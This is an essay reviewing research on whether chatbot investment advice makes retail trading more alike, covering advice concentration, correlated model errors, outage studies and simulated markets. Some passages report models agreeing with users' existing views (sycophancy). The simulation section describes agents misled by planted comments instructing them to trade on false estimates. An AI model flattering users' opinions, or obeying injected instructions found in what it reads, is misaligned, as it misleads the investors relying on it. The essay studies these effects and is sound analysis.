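Before collecting their data, Carlin and colleagues checked whether the wording or tone of a request affected the answers, and found that it didn't. The answers do change when the user asks for something different. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) studied questions about spending and investing that 1,000 adults had written themselves. GPT-5.2 generally advised these people to build up savings, put money into diversified stock funds and hold fewer stocks as they got older. Blumberg reports that the models often named index funds from Vanguard or Fidelity, even when nobody had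 asked for a product.

One likely reason is that the request determines which kind of text the model draws on. "Which shares will beat the market?" resembles a headline about hot stocks, while "How should I invest?" resembles a personal-finance guide. In The Wealth Advisor's *I asked ChatGPT pick my 2026 investment portfolio*, ChatGPT answered a request for a whole portfolio with a list of broad funds and cited financial planning guides to justify the amount in stocks.

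Advice to buy funds can be even more uniform than advice to buy shares. In Baldinger's data from Mezzi, one Vanguard fund received 54 percent of the recommendations, so two recommendations picked at random would both be for that fund at least 29 percent of the time. But even a very large crowd buying a broad index fund would hardly favour one company over another.

Chatbots have not always answered general questions cautiously. Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025), in *Biased echoes*, asked three popular chatbots how someone should invest $10,000, varying the investor's age and willingness to take risks. The suggested portfolios were riskier than a low-cost global index fund on all five measures, and attempts to correct the bias only partly worked. The title refers to biases echoed from the training data, so the study is better evidence of shared preferences than of flattery. The models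 were older than GPT-5.2, and newer ones may give better advice.

| Study | Models | Request | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlin and colleagues | ChatGPT 5.0 and 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast | Shares to beat an index | A few big technology companies |
| Choukhmane and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | People's own questions about spending and investing | Diversified stock funds |
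| Baldinger | ChatGPT and Gemini, from November 2024 | Mezzi users' own questions | When recommending a purchase, mostly funds |
| Winder and colleagues | Three chatbots available by 2025 | How to invest $10,000 | Riskier than a global index fund |

Small differences in how people write can also change the advice they get. Blumberg reports that the advice women received would leave them nearly $60,000 poorer than men at retirement. Choukhmane and colleagues attribute two-thirds of the gender gap in recommended stock holdings to men and women writing different questions. The other third appeared when the researchers attached different gender labels to identical questions.

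Better questions can also improve share tips, though they take work. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026), in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, had four chatbots rate the 35 companies in Spain's main share index each month from April 2025 to January 2026. The chatbots used outdated information and made calculation errors. With a detailed procedure and a person correcting the mistakes, they could beat the market, although ten months is a short test. Few people who want a quick tip will do that. Beginners often start by asking for one, so many of them probably ask the question that leads chatbots to recommend famous shares.

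### How much does the client's situation matter?

In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) invented 1,000 clients who differed in age, income, savings, debts, time horizon and several other traits. They asked GPT-4o and three versions of the newer GPT-5.4 to divide each client's money among 20 products, such as index funds, bonds and savings accounts. They then fitted a simpler statistical model to predict the advice from each client's traits and see which traits mattered.

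The client's stated tolerance for risk mattered most for the amount in stocks. It carried 88 percent of the predictive weight with GPT-4o and 55 percent with the full version of GPT-5.4. Ross and Lo call this "heuristic collapse", the reduction of a complicated decision to one or two inputs. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the weights of the different traits, they measure it as

concentration = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²,

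which equals 1 when a single trait decides everything. GPT-4o scored 0.78, as if its advice on stocks depended on 1/0.78, or about 1.3, equally important traits. For GPT-5.4, risk tolerance alone contributes 0.31 to the score, so the equivalent is at most 3.3 traits.

Clients still got noticeably different portfolios. With GPT-5.4, the average similarity score implies that two random clients had about 53 percent of their money in the same products. Some overlap is inevitable with only 20 products to choose from. The figure rose to about 60 percent when the model had to search the web first, and Ross and Lo suspect that searching pulled everyone's advice towards the same current products. GPT-4o's portfolios overlapped by about 41 percent with or without a search.

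Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025) reach a more positive conclusion in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*. They tested 32 models on 64 investor profiles that varied in risk preference, home country, sustainability preference, gender and experience. The models generally gave suitable advice that took important traits into account, and larger models did this better than smaller ones. The recommended portfolios would have performed about as well as professionally managed ones. Some models favoured companies from the investor's own country, as human investors often do. This would make advice more alike within each country.

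In both studies, advice depends heavily on stated risk tolerance, but the studies differ on whether it should. A 30-year-old and a 70-year-old might both call themselves aggressive investors, but the older one has less time to recover from a crash. Ross and Lo argue that a suitable recommendation has to reflect how much risk someone can afford as well as how much they want. Their argument seems right to me, though it concerns the quality of the advice more than whether everyone gets the same advice.

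The risk question also makes advice less stable than it looks. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) tested several models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, on profiles of 800 households. Repeating the same question changed the recommended share of stocks by 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the model, but for households whose risk answer changed, the recommendation moved by 24 to 35 points. A one-level change in the answer moved it by about 20 to 28 points, around twice the difference in stock holdings between real households with different answers.

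This could make personal advice a cause of correlated trading. Ross and Lo note that people overstate their tolerance for risk when markets are rising and understate it after losses. Suppose a million users have $50,000 each, and a rally leads a fifth of them to report a risk tolerance one level higher. If they follow advice that correctly reflects their new answers, they will put another $2 billion to $3 billion into stocks after prices have risen.

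### Why a second chatbot confirms little

People can check a tip by asking another company's chatbot, but the answers may not be independent. Zhang collected daily recommendations on 24 large, mostly technology shares from Claude, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek between 17 February and 24 November 2026. On 189 occasions, all three gave a Buy or Sell recommendation on the same share on the same day. In calm markets, 97.0 percent of these cases were unanimous Buys, compared with 95.6 percent after the market fell.

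Zhang scored each call by whether the share had moved in the predicted direction about a month later. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.96. The formula for the effective number of investors also works for three advisers:

effective number = 3/(1 + 2 × 0.96) = 1.03.

The models were right about 60 percent of the time on average. If their errors had been independent, the majority answer would have been right 64.9 percent of the time. It was right 59.9 percent of the time, so using two extra models did not improve accuracy.

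The effective number of 1.03 can't show whether the models agreed because they shared a bias or because they all interpreted the evidence correctly. Near-total agreement makes a high error correlation almost automatic. When all three models output Buy, they are all right if the price rises and all wrong if it falls. Three excellent forecasters who agreed this often would also have an effective number close to 1.

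Zhang also excluded days when a model recommended Hold, which hides much of the disagreement. All three models gave a Buy or Sell call for the same share on the same day in fewer than 6 percent of possible cases. DeepSeek recommended Sell in 205 of its calls (27.5 percent), compared with 1.8 percent for Claude and 8.5 percent for Gemini. Most of those Sells came when at least one other model had made no Buy or Sell call, so the 97 percent figure leaves them out. DeepSeek also recommended Buy less often as the market fell in the autumn, while Claude continued to recommend it nearly every time.

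Unanimous Buys had some value. In calm markets they were right 61.9 percent of the time, while the sampled shares rose in 53.2 percent of such periods. But this result comes from 97 cases, many covering overlapping weeks, and from shares that tend to swing more than the market.

A made-up example shows why agreement among similar advisers is weak evidence. Suppose one chatbot says Buy, and you consequently think there is a 60 percent chance that the share will rise. You ask a second chatbot, which after a Buy from the first also says Buy 98 percent of the time when the share is going to rise and 96 percent of the time when it is going to fall. If it says Buy, your estimate should be

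(0.6 × 0.98)/(0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.96) = 60.5 percent.

Agreement from an independent adviser who is right 60 percent of the time would raise the estimate to 69 percent. If the second chatbot says Sell, the estimate should drop to about 43 percent. So it may be worth asking a second chatbot in case it disagrees, but its agreement should add little confidence. As with persuasion bias, people risk counting one opinion twice.

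Broader evidence suggests that different models make the same mistakes. Zhang cites research by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) that found substantial error correlation across more than 300 language models. The correlation was highest among the larger and more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. Second opinions from better models may therefore be less independent.

Chatbots can still disagree if they have learned from different text. Boing Boing's *Harvard: ChatGPT has a "foreign bias" on stock picks* describes a test in which Charles C.Y. Wang of Harvard Business School had ChatGPT and DeepSeek assess about 5,000 Chinese companies. ChatGPT predicted share prices 12.5 percent higher than DeepSeek did and recommended buying more often, but its forecast errors were 13 percent larger. The proposed explanation is that Chinese media had covered these companies negatively,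 and ChatGPT's training data included little of that coverage. Models probably share more sources on American technology companies, because people around the world write about them in English.

### When the user already has an opinion

Someone who asks "I think Nvidia will double, so should I buy more?" gives the chatbot an opinion as well as a question. The experiment in *The Double-Edged Mind*, which used Gemini 2.0 Flash, found that the questions people ask can lead even an unbiased chatbot to support what they want to believe. Stocktwits users build an echo chamber in a similar way, through the accounts they follow.

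Models also move towards opinions they find in a text. In *Fin-Bias*, Hu and Zhao (2026) gave 18 models a set of 8,868 analysts' reports on companies, each several pages long, and asked for a rating of bullish, neutral or bearish. When they removed the opening sentence, which contained the analyst's rating, GPT-5 agreed with the analyst 87.4 percent of the time. Including that sentence raised agreement to 94.6 percent, which cut the disagreement by more than half.

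Hu and Zhao also replaced the analyst's real rating with a false one, and even advanced models sometimes adopted it although the rest of the report pointed elsewhere. When the models were shown the real rating, their forecasts were right about 33 percent of the time, roughly what guessing among three options would achieve. A user's opinion could have a smaller effect than an analyst's rating, because a hunch carries less authority, or a larger one if the company has trained the chatbot to please.

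Sabat (2026), in *Do AI Assistants Reinforce Investor Beliefs*, brings sameness and agreement together. He compared a model that had only learned to continue text with a version that had further training as a conversational assistant, and the assistant was consistently more bullish. He explains its replies as a combination of a learned bullish default and a response to the user's own view. In a simplified form,

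reply = d + kv,

where v is the user's view, d is the default and k is how far the reply follows the user. Suppose views run from −10 for very bearish to +10 for very bullish, with d = 3 and k = 0.5. A bull whose view is +6 gets a reply of +6, and a bear whose view is −6 gets a reply of 0. If there are equally many of each, the average reply is +3. The chatbot has partly agreed with everyone, but the whole crowd is now more bullish than before.

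If 80 percent of users are bulls, about the proportion among Stocktwits posts marked bullish or bearish, the average reply is +4.8. A chatbot that ignored users' opinions would average +3. Agreeing with users therefore makes the advice more varied only when their opinions differ. During a craze, when most people asking about a share already like it, agreeing with them makes the replies more one-sided.

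Irrelevant details can also influence the advice. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, showed eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, a cheerful or gloomy picture before each investment choice. Each model chose between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that either gained or lost $10. A good stock gained 75 percent of the time and a bad one 25 percent, so the stock had a higher expected return than the bond only if it was more than 80 percent likely to be good. Cheerful pictures raised the rate of choosing the stock by 16.8 percentage points but hardly changed the models' estimates of whether it was good. The GPT-5 models were less susceptible.

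Zheng points out that such distortions may cancel out if they differ from user to user, but not if many users share the same cue. If thousands of people write anxious messages on the day of a crash, a similar effect might make the advice to all of them more cautious at once.

### How much comes from Reddit?

Forum posts can reach a chatbot's answer through its training or through a web search when the user asks a question. A model that finished training in the spring can't have learned about the June 2026 rally in Wendy's stock from training, but a search could find the posts within minutes. Ross and Lo found that the models they tested almost never searched when search was available, and did so in only 0.7 percent of cases when the instructions encouraged it. Products that search by default would pick up a new craze much faster.

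It is not publicly known how often chatbots rely on Reddit for investment answers. CFA Institute (2026), the professional association for investment analysts, argues that training text in general covers some companies more than others. Analysts and journalists write constantly about large companies, technology companies get the headlines, and meme stocks attract intense discussion on social media. A model trained on this text may absorb the imbalance. This is compatible with Gupta's suggestion that Reddit explains the preference for index funds, because different parts of Reddit promote very different investments.

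When Carlin and colleagues asked chatbots to recommend shares, they mostly got giant technology companies, which both forums and newspapers discuss. If r/wallstreetbets were the dominant source, the answers should have included many meme stocks. The chatbots' bullish default doesn't point specifically to forums either, because professional analysts are also bullish. In Hu and Zhao's sample, 72 percent of the analysts' ratings were bullish and only 0.3 percent were bearish. Sabat's comparison suggests that conversational training then adds to whatever optimism the text contained.

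Some of the forum text now comes from AI too. Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance*, found that AI-assisted posts on r/wallstreetbets became more common after surges in retail buying. These posts tended to be emotional and were associated with the spread of other users' mood. On the investment site Seeking Alpha, AI-assisted posts tended to be analytical, and their optimism or pessimism helped predict returns. A chatbot that searches r/wallstreetbets during a rally may therefore find posts that people wrote with another chatbot's help because the price had already risen.

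## Has the use of chatbots already made retail trading more alike?

If a chatbot leads its users to similar trades, retail trades should become less alike whenever it stops working. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) tested this using ChatGPT outages, as researchers had already done with broker outages. It concludes that ChatGPT made retail investors' opinions and trades more similar and the market more volatile. But its most direct measure of crowding didn't change significantly during the outages, and professionals who lost access at the same time may have caused several of the other changes.

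### Twenty-one outages

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a record of its service failures. The study uses the 21 full outages in 2023 and 2024 that overlapped with American trading hours. They lasted from 16 minutes to a whole trading day, averaging 101 minutes. OpenAI explained 11 of them in its reports, and the causes, such as software bugs and power failures, were unrelated to share prices.

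He divided the trading day into five-minute intervals and compared each interval of an outage with the same minutes, for the same share, on the five previous trading days. For example, ChatGPT went down at 12:41 p.m. on Monday 20 March 2023 and stayed down until the market closed. He compared the 40 intervals of that outage with the same 40 on the Monday, Tuesday, Thursday and Friday of the week before, leaving out Wednesday because ChatGPT had failed that day too. This method controls for lasting differences between companies and for the usual pattern of trading within a day.

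The study identifies retail trades by their prices. Brokers often send retail orders to a trading firm instead of an exchange, and the firm improves on the best public price by a fraction of a cent. A purchase might take place at $20.008 and a sale at $20.002. The study counts off-exchange trades priced 0.1 to 0.4 cents below a whole cent as retail purchases, and those priced 0.1 to 0.4 cents above as retail sales. The method misses retail trades at other prices. The study also excludes shares and intervals with little retail trading, which leaves 2,340 shares, with a median of 36 retail trades per interval.

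The table shows the main results. In the last column, 10 percent means that a difference at least this large would arise by chance no more than one time in ten if outages had no effect.

| Measure | Change during outages | Significance level |
|---|---|---|
| Retail trading volume | −5.6% | 5% |
| Number of retail trades | −6.3% | 5% |
| Disagreement, inferred from volume | Higher | 1% |
| Share prices moving with their industry or the market | Less | 10% |
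| Size of the retail order imbalance | No clear change | Not significant |
| Gap between quoted buying and selling prices | −2.5% | 5% |
| Price movement after a trade | −15% | 5% |
| Volatility specific to one company | −12.1% | 1% |
| Volatility shared by an industry | −20.6% | 1% |
| Volatility of the whole market | −27.5% | 1% |

He describes ChatGPT as a "belief homogenizer" that gives its users similar views about one company and about many companies at once, so their mistakes no longer cancel out. That would explain why market-wide volatility fell the most when ChatGPT was unavailable. This is correlated trading from a common source, although the paper calls it herding.

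Similar trades could also mean that many people had understood the same news correctly, so the study looks at prices afterwards. Normally, prices fell in the 15 minutes after heavy retail selling but tended to recover over the next three to five days. The study treats this as a sign of overreaction, because good information should have a lasting effect on the price. The pattern weakened during outages.

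During ChatGPT outages, retail investors also leaned further towards buying after an overnight price fall and selling after a rise. Trading this way means taking the other side of other investors' trades, which makes trading cheaper for everyone. The study suggests that ChatGPT discourages such trading by drawing everyone's attention to the same news.

### Do these results show more similar trading?

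If ChatGPT pushed retail investors to the same side of the market, their order imbalance should have shrunk during its outages. The imbalance averaged about 29 percent in either direction, roughly what 65 purchases and 35 sales would produce. During outages it rose by about half a percentage point instead of falling, though that could easily be chance. The margin of error leaves room for a fall of only about 0.2 points. Having fewer trades per interval makes lopsided splits slightly more common by chance, which might hide a small fall but probably not a large one.

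The imbalance did swing about 1 percent more from one interval to the next during outages, and He concludes from this that ChatGPT normally coordinates trading. By a rough calculation, the drop in the number of trades alone would produce about a third of that increase. A steadier imbalance also isn't necessarily a larger one. If 65 percent of trades are purchases all afternoon, the imbalance is steady but no more one-sided than if purchases swung between 65 and 35 percent.

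The measures of disagreement are based on trading data, not on direct observation of investors' opinions. One is a share's retail turnover, the fraction of its shares that retail investors traded, minus the turnover of the whole market. Suppose these are normally 2 and 10 units. If an outage cuts the first to 1.9 and the second to 9.4, the measure rises from −8 to −7.5, so retail investors appear to disagree more even though everyone has only traded less. Another measure is how much retail trading exceeds what price changes would predict. It could also rise if professionals withdrew and prices moved less.

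Some of the evidence that shares moved together less during outages also has a technical problem. The comparison periods combined up to five days, so they contained about five times as many intervals as the outages. Within an industry, the strongest common pattern explained 14.1 percent of the variation in five-minute returns during outages, compared with 20.8 percent at other times. For retail order imbalances, the same method gave 1.5 percent during outages and 2.5 percent at other times within industries, with no significant difference across the whole market.

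The shorter the record, the more shares appear to move together by chance. He therefore subtracts the amount of shared movement that unrelated shares would show in a record of the same length. That removes too much when shares really do move together, because a real pattern leaves less room for an accidental one. By a rough calculation, 30 shares that all had a correlation of 0.2 with each other would score about 12 percent over 20 intervals and about 16 percent over 100, solely because the record was longer. This bias could account for much of the gap within industries. It doesn't affect the separate measure in the table, but that result is significant only at the 10 percent level.

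The fall in market volatility is suspiciously large. Retail investors accounted for about 12 percent of all trading around the Robinhood outage of March 2020. If that share still held, a 5.6 percent drop in their trading would reduce total trading by only about 0.7 percent. Such a small change seems unlikely to cut market volatility by more than a quarter. Professionals, who trade far more, lost ChatGPT at the same time and may account for some of the fall.

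Some of the comparison days were also unusual. The days before the outage of 20 March 2023 came just after Silicon Valley Bank failed, when markets were very volatile. On 26 December 2024, a quiet day, ChatGPT was down from 2 to 4 p.m. The comparison afternoons for that outage included 18 December, when American shares fell by almost 3 percent after a Federal Reserve announcement at 2 p.m. The study checks that its results hold without the outages that coincided with major economic news, but this doesn't remove such news from the comparison days. With only 21 outages, a few mismatches like these could matter a lot.

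He also repeated the test as if each outage had happened a day earlier. Retail trading was lower at those times too, by roughly half as much as during the real outages. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but it suggests that some of the drop during the real outages may have been chance.

The evidence of overreaction is also mixed. For sales, the difference between outages and normal times is mostly significant only at the 10 percent level. The paper's table shows a stronger result for purchases, which its text doesn't discuss. Shares that retail investors bought heavily during outages did worse over the next three days than shares they bought heavily at normal times, a difference significant at the 1 percent level. Taken at face value, this result means people chose better purchases when they could use ChatGPT. The paper treats sales as a cleaner test because people can sell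 only what they own and are more likely to think before selling, but that isn't a good reason to disregard the purchases.

The study has no data on what users asked ChatGPT, what it answered or what they then traded. The study could also understate the influence of chatbots in general, because some users may have switched to a competitor during an outage. And for most of 2023, when 15 of the 21 outages happened, many users couldn't ask ChatGPT to search the web for current news. A chatbot that can search for news might affect the day's trading much more.

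### Informed trading or shared mistakes?

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, had earlier used a similar method and reached a more favourable conclusion. They studied eight outages between February and August 2023. Two articles from the researchers' university differ on how much total trading in American shares fell. Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*, gives a figure of about 10 percent, while Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, gives about 6 percent.

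Chong reports that trading didn't fall noticeably until about 30 minutes into a ChatGPT outage, so people seem to have used ChatGPT to decide what to do rather than to place their trades. The drop was larger for companies that had published news that day. It was also larger among institutions than among retail investors, which supports the suspicion that professionals contributed to the market-wide changes in the later study.

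Both studies found that prices were less volatile during outages and that each trade moved them less. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of informed traders. Suppose a market-maker buys shares at $20 from someone who has just understood a bad report, and the price falls to $19.50 when everyone else does. The market-maker loses 50 cents a share. To protect itself, it adjusts its prices quickly when people trade and keeps a wider gap between its buying and selling prices. If informed traders stay away, it can adjust more slowly and narrow the gap. But it can also do this if its customers are no longer all buying the same thing at once, so the findings fit either explanation.

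Later price movements are a better guide, because informed trading should make prices more accurate. Cheng and colleagues found that ChatGPT-assisted trading made share prices more informative about companies in the long run. They estimated how much of this trading each share attracted from how far its volume dropped during ChatGPT outages, according to an earlier draft, *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2024). Shares with larger drops may differ in other ways, so this finding is less secure than the drop in trading itself. Both studies could be partly right if professionals traded on better information while some retail investors overreacted.

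When Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, the gap between buying and selling prices widened instead of narrowing. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, also found that analysts' forecasts became less accurate during the ban. Investors rely on those forecasts, and a ban lasts long enough for them to get worse, whereas an outage of an hour or two mostly affects people who wanted to use ChatGPT right then.

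Studies of outages can therefore miss much of a chatbot's influence, as cryptocurrency trading shows. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compared 5,868 service failures at AI providers with activity on Ethereum and a related network. These public ledgers record both new trading programs and the trades they make. On the day of an eight-hour failure, the number of Ethereum addresses releasing a new trading program fell by about a third, but existing programs kept trading as usual. Someone who saw only the trades would have concluded that these traders didn't depend on AI. Similarly, an investor who chose her funds with ChatGPT last month still holds them when it is offline.

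### Trading since ChatGPT's launch

Comparing the market before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 can capture these slower effects. Zhang cites J. Wang's *Large language models, price discovery, and synchronized trading* (2026), which found that order flow, the stream of buy and sell orders, became more one-sided in hard-to-understand firms after the launch. This is consistent with people relying on the same models and therefore making the same errors. The effect would plausibly appear first in these firms, because investors have less judgement of their own to weigh against the chatbot's.

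This is closer to direct evidence of crowding than most of the outage results, because it concerns how one-sided the orders were. But much else has changed since 2022, including interest rates and enthusiasm for AI companies, and some of these changes may have affected firms with hard-to-read reports differently from others. One-sided orders can also be correct if a chatbot helps many people notice the same real problem in a complicated report.

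Other evidence suggests that the benefits are greater when there is more to read about a company. CXO Advisory's *AIs Changing Markets?* summarises research by Jenny Stanco and Kee Chung, who compared the year before the launch with the year after. Prices became calmer and more efficient at companies with a lot of public information, while the change was small or absent at companies with little. The calmer prices are weak evidence on their own because 2022 was a turbulent year for shares, but He also found smaller signs of overreaction at companies with more recent news. If both results hold, shared mistakes are a bigger concern at obscure companies, where a crowd of retail investors can also move the price more easily.

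Research by Chang, Dong, Martin and Zhou suggests that retail trades became more closely aligned with AI-measured sentiment in the news after ChatGPT became widely available. In WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025), Xiumin Martin, one of the researchers, says ChatGPT appears to be narrowing the information gap between professionals and some retail investors. The same trades may be both better informed and more alike. If a thousand people misread an earnings call in different ways, their trades partly cancel out, but if ChatGPT explains the call correctly to all of them, their trades become both better and more similar.

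Online discussions let researchers observe opinions directly instead of inferring them from trading volume. *Social Finance in the Age of AI* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a commercial detector to estimate how likely AI was to have written each of more than 130,000 articles and posts on Seeking Alpha and r/wallstreetbets. The tone of the comments under a fully AI-written post varied about 10 percent less than usual. On r/wallstreetbets, such posts also drew 7 to 9 percent more comments, and the stock discussed was more likely to have its biggest daily gain in weeks. But AI use on the forum was about 50 percent higher after heavy retail buying, when people probably agreed more anyway, so the similar comments may partly reflect a craze that was already under way.

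### How better individual trades can make a worse crowd

Suppose 10,000 investors each estimate what a share is worth. Working alone, each is typically off by $10, and the correlation between any two investors' errors is only 0.02. A chatbot then cuts the typical error to $6 but raises the correlation to 0.25. In a large crowd, the error of the average estimate is typically about

individual error × √(correlation).

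That gives an error in the average of $1.41 without the chatbot and $3 with it. Each investor is 40 percent more accurate, but the average, which has more influence on the price, is more than twice as far off. With errors of this size, the average gets worse whenever the chatbot raises the correlation above about 0.056. A user who compares her own results before and after using the chatbot would see only the improvement.

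The chatbot may help the market at first and do harm later, as more people use it. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* describes a model in which AI adds information to people's trades but also makes their errors more correlated. Market efficiency therefore rises and then falls as adoption spreads. A simplified example shows why. A company's value rises by $10, and people without a chatbot don't notice. People with one do notice, but they all share an error that is typically $8 in size. If a fraction u of investors use the chatbot and the price is the average of everyone's estimates, the typical squared gap between price and value is

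100(1 − u)² + 64u².

The first part is the news not reflected in the price, and the second is the shared error. The typical gap is $10 when no one uses the chatbot, about $6.20 when 60 percent do, and $8 when everyone does. In this example, the gap is still smaller when everyone uses the chatbot than when no one does, but a large enough shared error would reverse that.

Data from ChatGPT outages gave some support to the model. Prices took longer to reflect information during outages, and companies more exposed to ChatGPT use had larger gains in price efficiency after its launch. Those gains peaked after about ten and a half months, in the autumn of 2023. Growing use may explain the peak, but changes in the AI models or in the market might also explain it. Retail investors' trading profits also improved relative to those of institutions, whereas Cheng and colleagues found that institutions'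 trading depended more on ChatGPT.

Qiang Cheng accepts that his favourable result may not last. He told Lee that the improvement in efficiency came from relatively few people using ChatGPT to trade. If nearly everyone relied on one tool, there would "only be one voice in the market", and poor information could mislead the whole market. He also noted that large institutions use several competing models, although these can share the same faults.

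Diversification can have a similar double effect with much less danger. He cites research by Even-Tov, Lourie and Nekrasov in which Italy's ban on ChatGPT left investors with more volatile portfolios, whose holdings were more correlated with each other. ChatGPT had apparently been helping them spread their risks. If two people each replace a handful of different shares with the same index fund, as Mezzi's assistant tended to recommend, both are safer and their portfolios become identical. That puts little pressure on any one company's price while they hold the fund, but many such investors could still move the whole market if they sold on the same day.

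### What happened in the sell-off of autumn 2026?

Zhang reports that the Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by large technology companies, fell 19.7 percent between 7 October and 20 November 2026. Chatbots were in much wider use then than during the ChatGPT outages of 2023 and 2024, but none of the studies described here shows what retail investors who used chatbots did in those weeks. The two stock-market outage studies end in 2024 or earlier, and Zhang recorded what three models recommended but not whether anyone followed the recommendations.

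Because Claude kept recommending buying while DeepSeek became more cautious, people who followed them could have traded in opposite directions. Between mid-February and late November 2026, the Nasdaq-100 tended to do worse in the month after DeepSeek made more Sell recommendations. But Zhang had a median of only four DeepSeek calls a day and considers this result borderline. Users who told a chatbot that the fall had made them nervous may also have received more cautious advice than Zhang got from a standard daily request.

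A broker that lets customers connect a chatbot could compare trades during the sell-off by customers who had connected one with trades by similar customers who hadn't. Without such a comparison, even a rush of purchases by chatbot users would be hard to interpret. Robinhood's customers had already bought heavily on falling days in late September, and retail investors did the same in the crash of March 2020, before ChatGPT existed.

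## What do simulated markets show about many investors relying on a few models?

The effect of chatbots is hard to isolate in data from real markets, such as those from the ChatGPT outages. In a simulation, researchers decide what a share is worth, who trades it and what each trader knows, and they can rerun the same market with a single change. This can show that a mechanism works and what it depends on, but not how large the effect is in real markets, because the researchers also choose how strongly prices respond to orders and usually leave out professionals who would bet against a crowd. The simulated traders are also programs that act on every decision they reach, whereas most people who ask a chatbot about a share still decide for themselves whether to buy it.

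### Models that copy less

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated a well-known herding experiment with language models in place of people. In the original, by Cipriani and Guarino, 32 finance professionals in London traded an asset equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. They traded one after another in groups of eight, each with a private hint that was right 70 percent of the time. The price started at 50 and moved after every trade. If the first trader bought, it rose to 70. The next trader should then value the asset at about 84 after a positive hint and buy, or at 50 after a negative hint and sell. The price in this version already reflects what earlier trades revealed, so nobody gains by ignoring their own hint.

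Hansen and Lee gave the task to Meta's Llama 3, Amazon's Nova Pro and two versions of Claude. The models followed their hints fully in 61 percent of decisions, compared with 46 percent for the professionals. When the models traded the same way whatever the hint, they always traded against the crowd.

Not copying was sometimes a mistake, though. In a second version, the price moves slowly because the market-maker doubts that the traders know anything. After two purchases the price is only about 58, but a trader with a negative hint should value the asset at about 69 and buy. Copying made sense in just over a third of the models' decisions, but they never copied. Their explanations suggest that they often valued the asset from their own hint alone and ignored the earlier trades. When Hansen and Lee told them when copying would be profitable, they copied in 47 percent of decisions, and their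 average earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units. A company that tunes a model to make money could therefore also make it more likely to follow a crowd.

The result is weak evidence about investors who share a source, because each trader in the experiment gets a separate hint. If 1,000 investors each follow their own hint, about 700 will be right and the majority will push the price the right way. If they all get the same hint from one chatbot, there is a 30 percent chance that all 1,000 will be wrong. Hansen and Lee say their study does not cover the effects of many people using the same models.

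One of their variations does show how a shared mistake can arise. They changed the colours of the hints so that red meant good news and green meant bad news. Claude 3.5 then made the wrong choice every time, even though the instructions explained the colours. A thousand investors relying on that model would all have made the same error independently. Claude 3.7, a newer model, did about as well as it had with the original colours, so better models may avoid this mistake.

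### Shared information, true and false

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested whether better models behave more alike. They had seven models trade in 64 invented situations, which differed in how far the share's price was from its true value, how the price had moved recently and what analysts thought. For each model, they removed the part of its orders that the gap between price and value could explain, then compared what was left across models. Pairs of models with higher scores on general tests were more similar in this respect. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

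Averaging any number of such models could reduce the variance of the remainder only from 0.021 to about 0.010. The models were equivalent to about two independent ones, according to the formula for the effective number of investors.

The evidence for that estimate is limited, because each of the seven models appears in six of the 21 pairs. Similar remainders also don't necessarily mean shared errors, since two models that both give sensible weight to analysts' opinions will look alike, and a weak model that answers erratically won't resemble any other. But the result agrees with the tests of real chatbots, in which larger and more accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes.

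Ross and colleagues then put models into a simulated market for one share. Its true value started at 100, rose to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two-thirds. The models received an imprecise estimate of this value and traded alongside "noise traders", who bought and sold at random. The price stayed closer to the true value as the researchers replaced more of the noise traders with models. When models did all the trading, the average gap between price and true value was between 1.3 and 2.1, depending on the model. Their agreement helped because they were all responding to the same accurate information.

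In a further test, every model received eight comments in each round claiming that the estimate was 25 to 30 percent too high and telling it to trade on a lower one. If the estimate was 120 and the price was 100, a model that followed the comments would value the share below 100 and sell. When models did all the trading, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone. Only 42 to 68 percent of the models' orders moved the price towards the share's true value, compared with 100 percent when the comments were neutral.

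The false comments were an extreme case because they were unanimous, lasted for the whole simulation and gave the models instructions, and the simulation had no professional to buy the underpriced share. A crowd of people who believed the same comments would have made the same mistake. The market simulations also don't establish what the paper's title suggests. Each market contained only one kind of model, and the main comparison was between models and random traders. Only three models were available to test whether better ones did more damage. The results are better evidence that a common source makes accurate information more useful and false information more harmful.

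### Does a mix of models help?

Using models from several companies can protect a market from one model's errors only if the different models trade. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, found that the wording of a news item can change which models trade. Their simulated markets had 15 agents, programs that make their own trading decisions. Five used Mistral, five Qwen and five Llama, all small models that anyone can download.

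In one test, a company announced it was laying off a fifth of its workforce. Some agents read only the facts, while others read a version that also explained the consequences and described how traders were reacting. The table shows total orders in the announcement round across 30 runs of each version.

| Model | Facts only: buys | Facts only: sells | With explanation: buys | With explanation: sells |
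|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 21 | 0 | 112 | 0 |
| Qwen | 5 | 67 | 9 | 51 |
| Llama | 7 | 20 | 4 | 19 |
| Total | 33 | 87 | 125 | 70 |

With the plain version, the agents made 54 more sales than purchases. With the version that included the explanation, they made 55 more purchases than sales, mainly because the Mistral agents traded more. Those agents were a third of the total in both cases, but their share of the orders rose from 17.5 percent to 57.4 percent.

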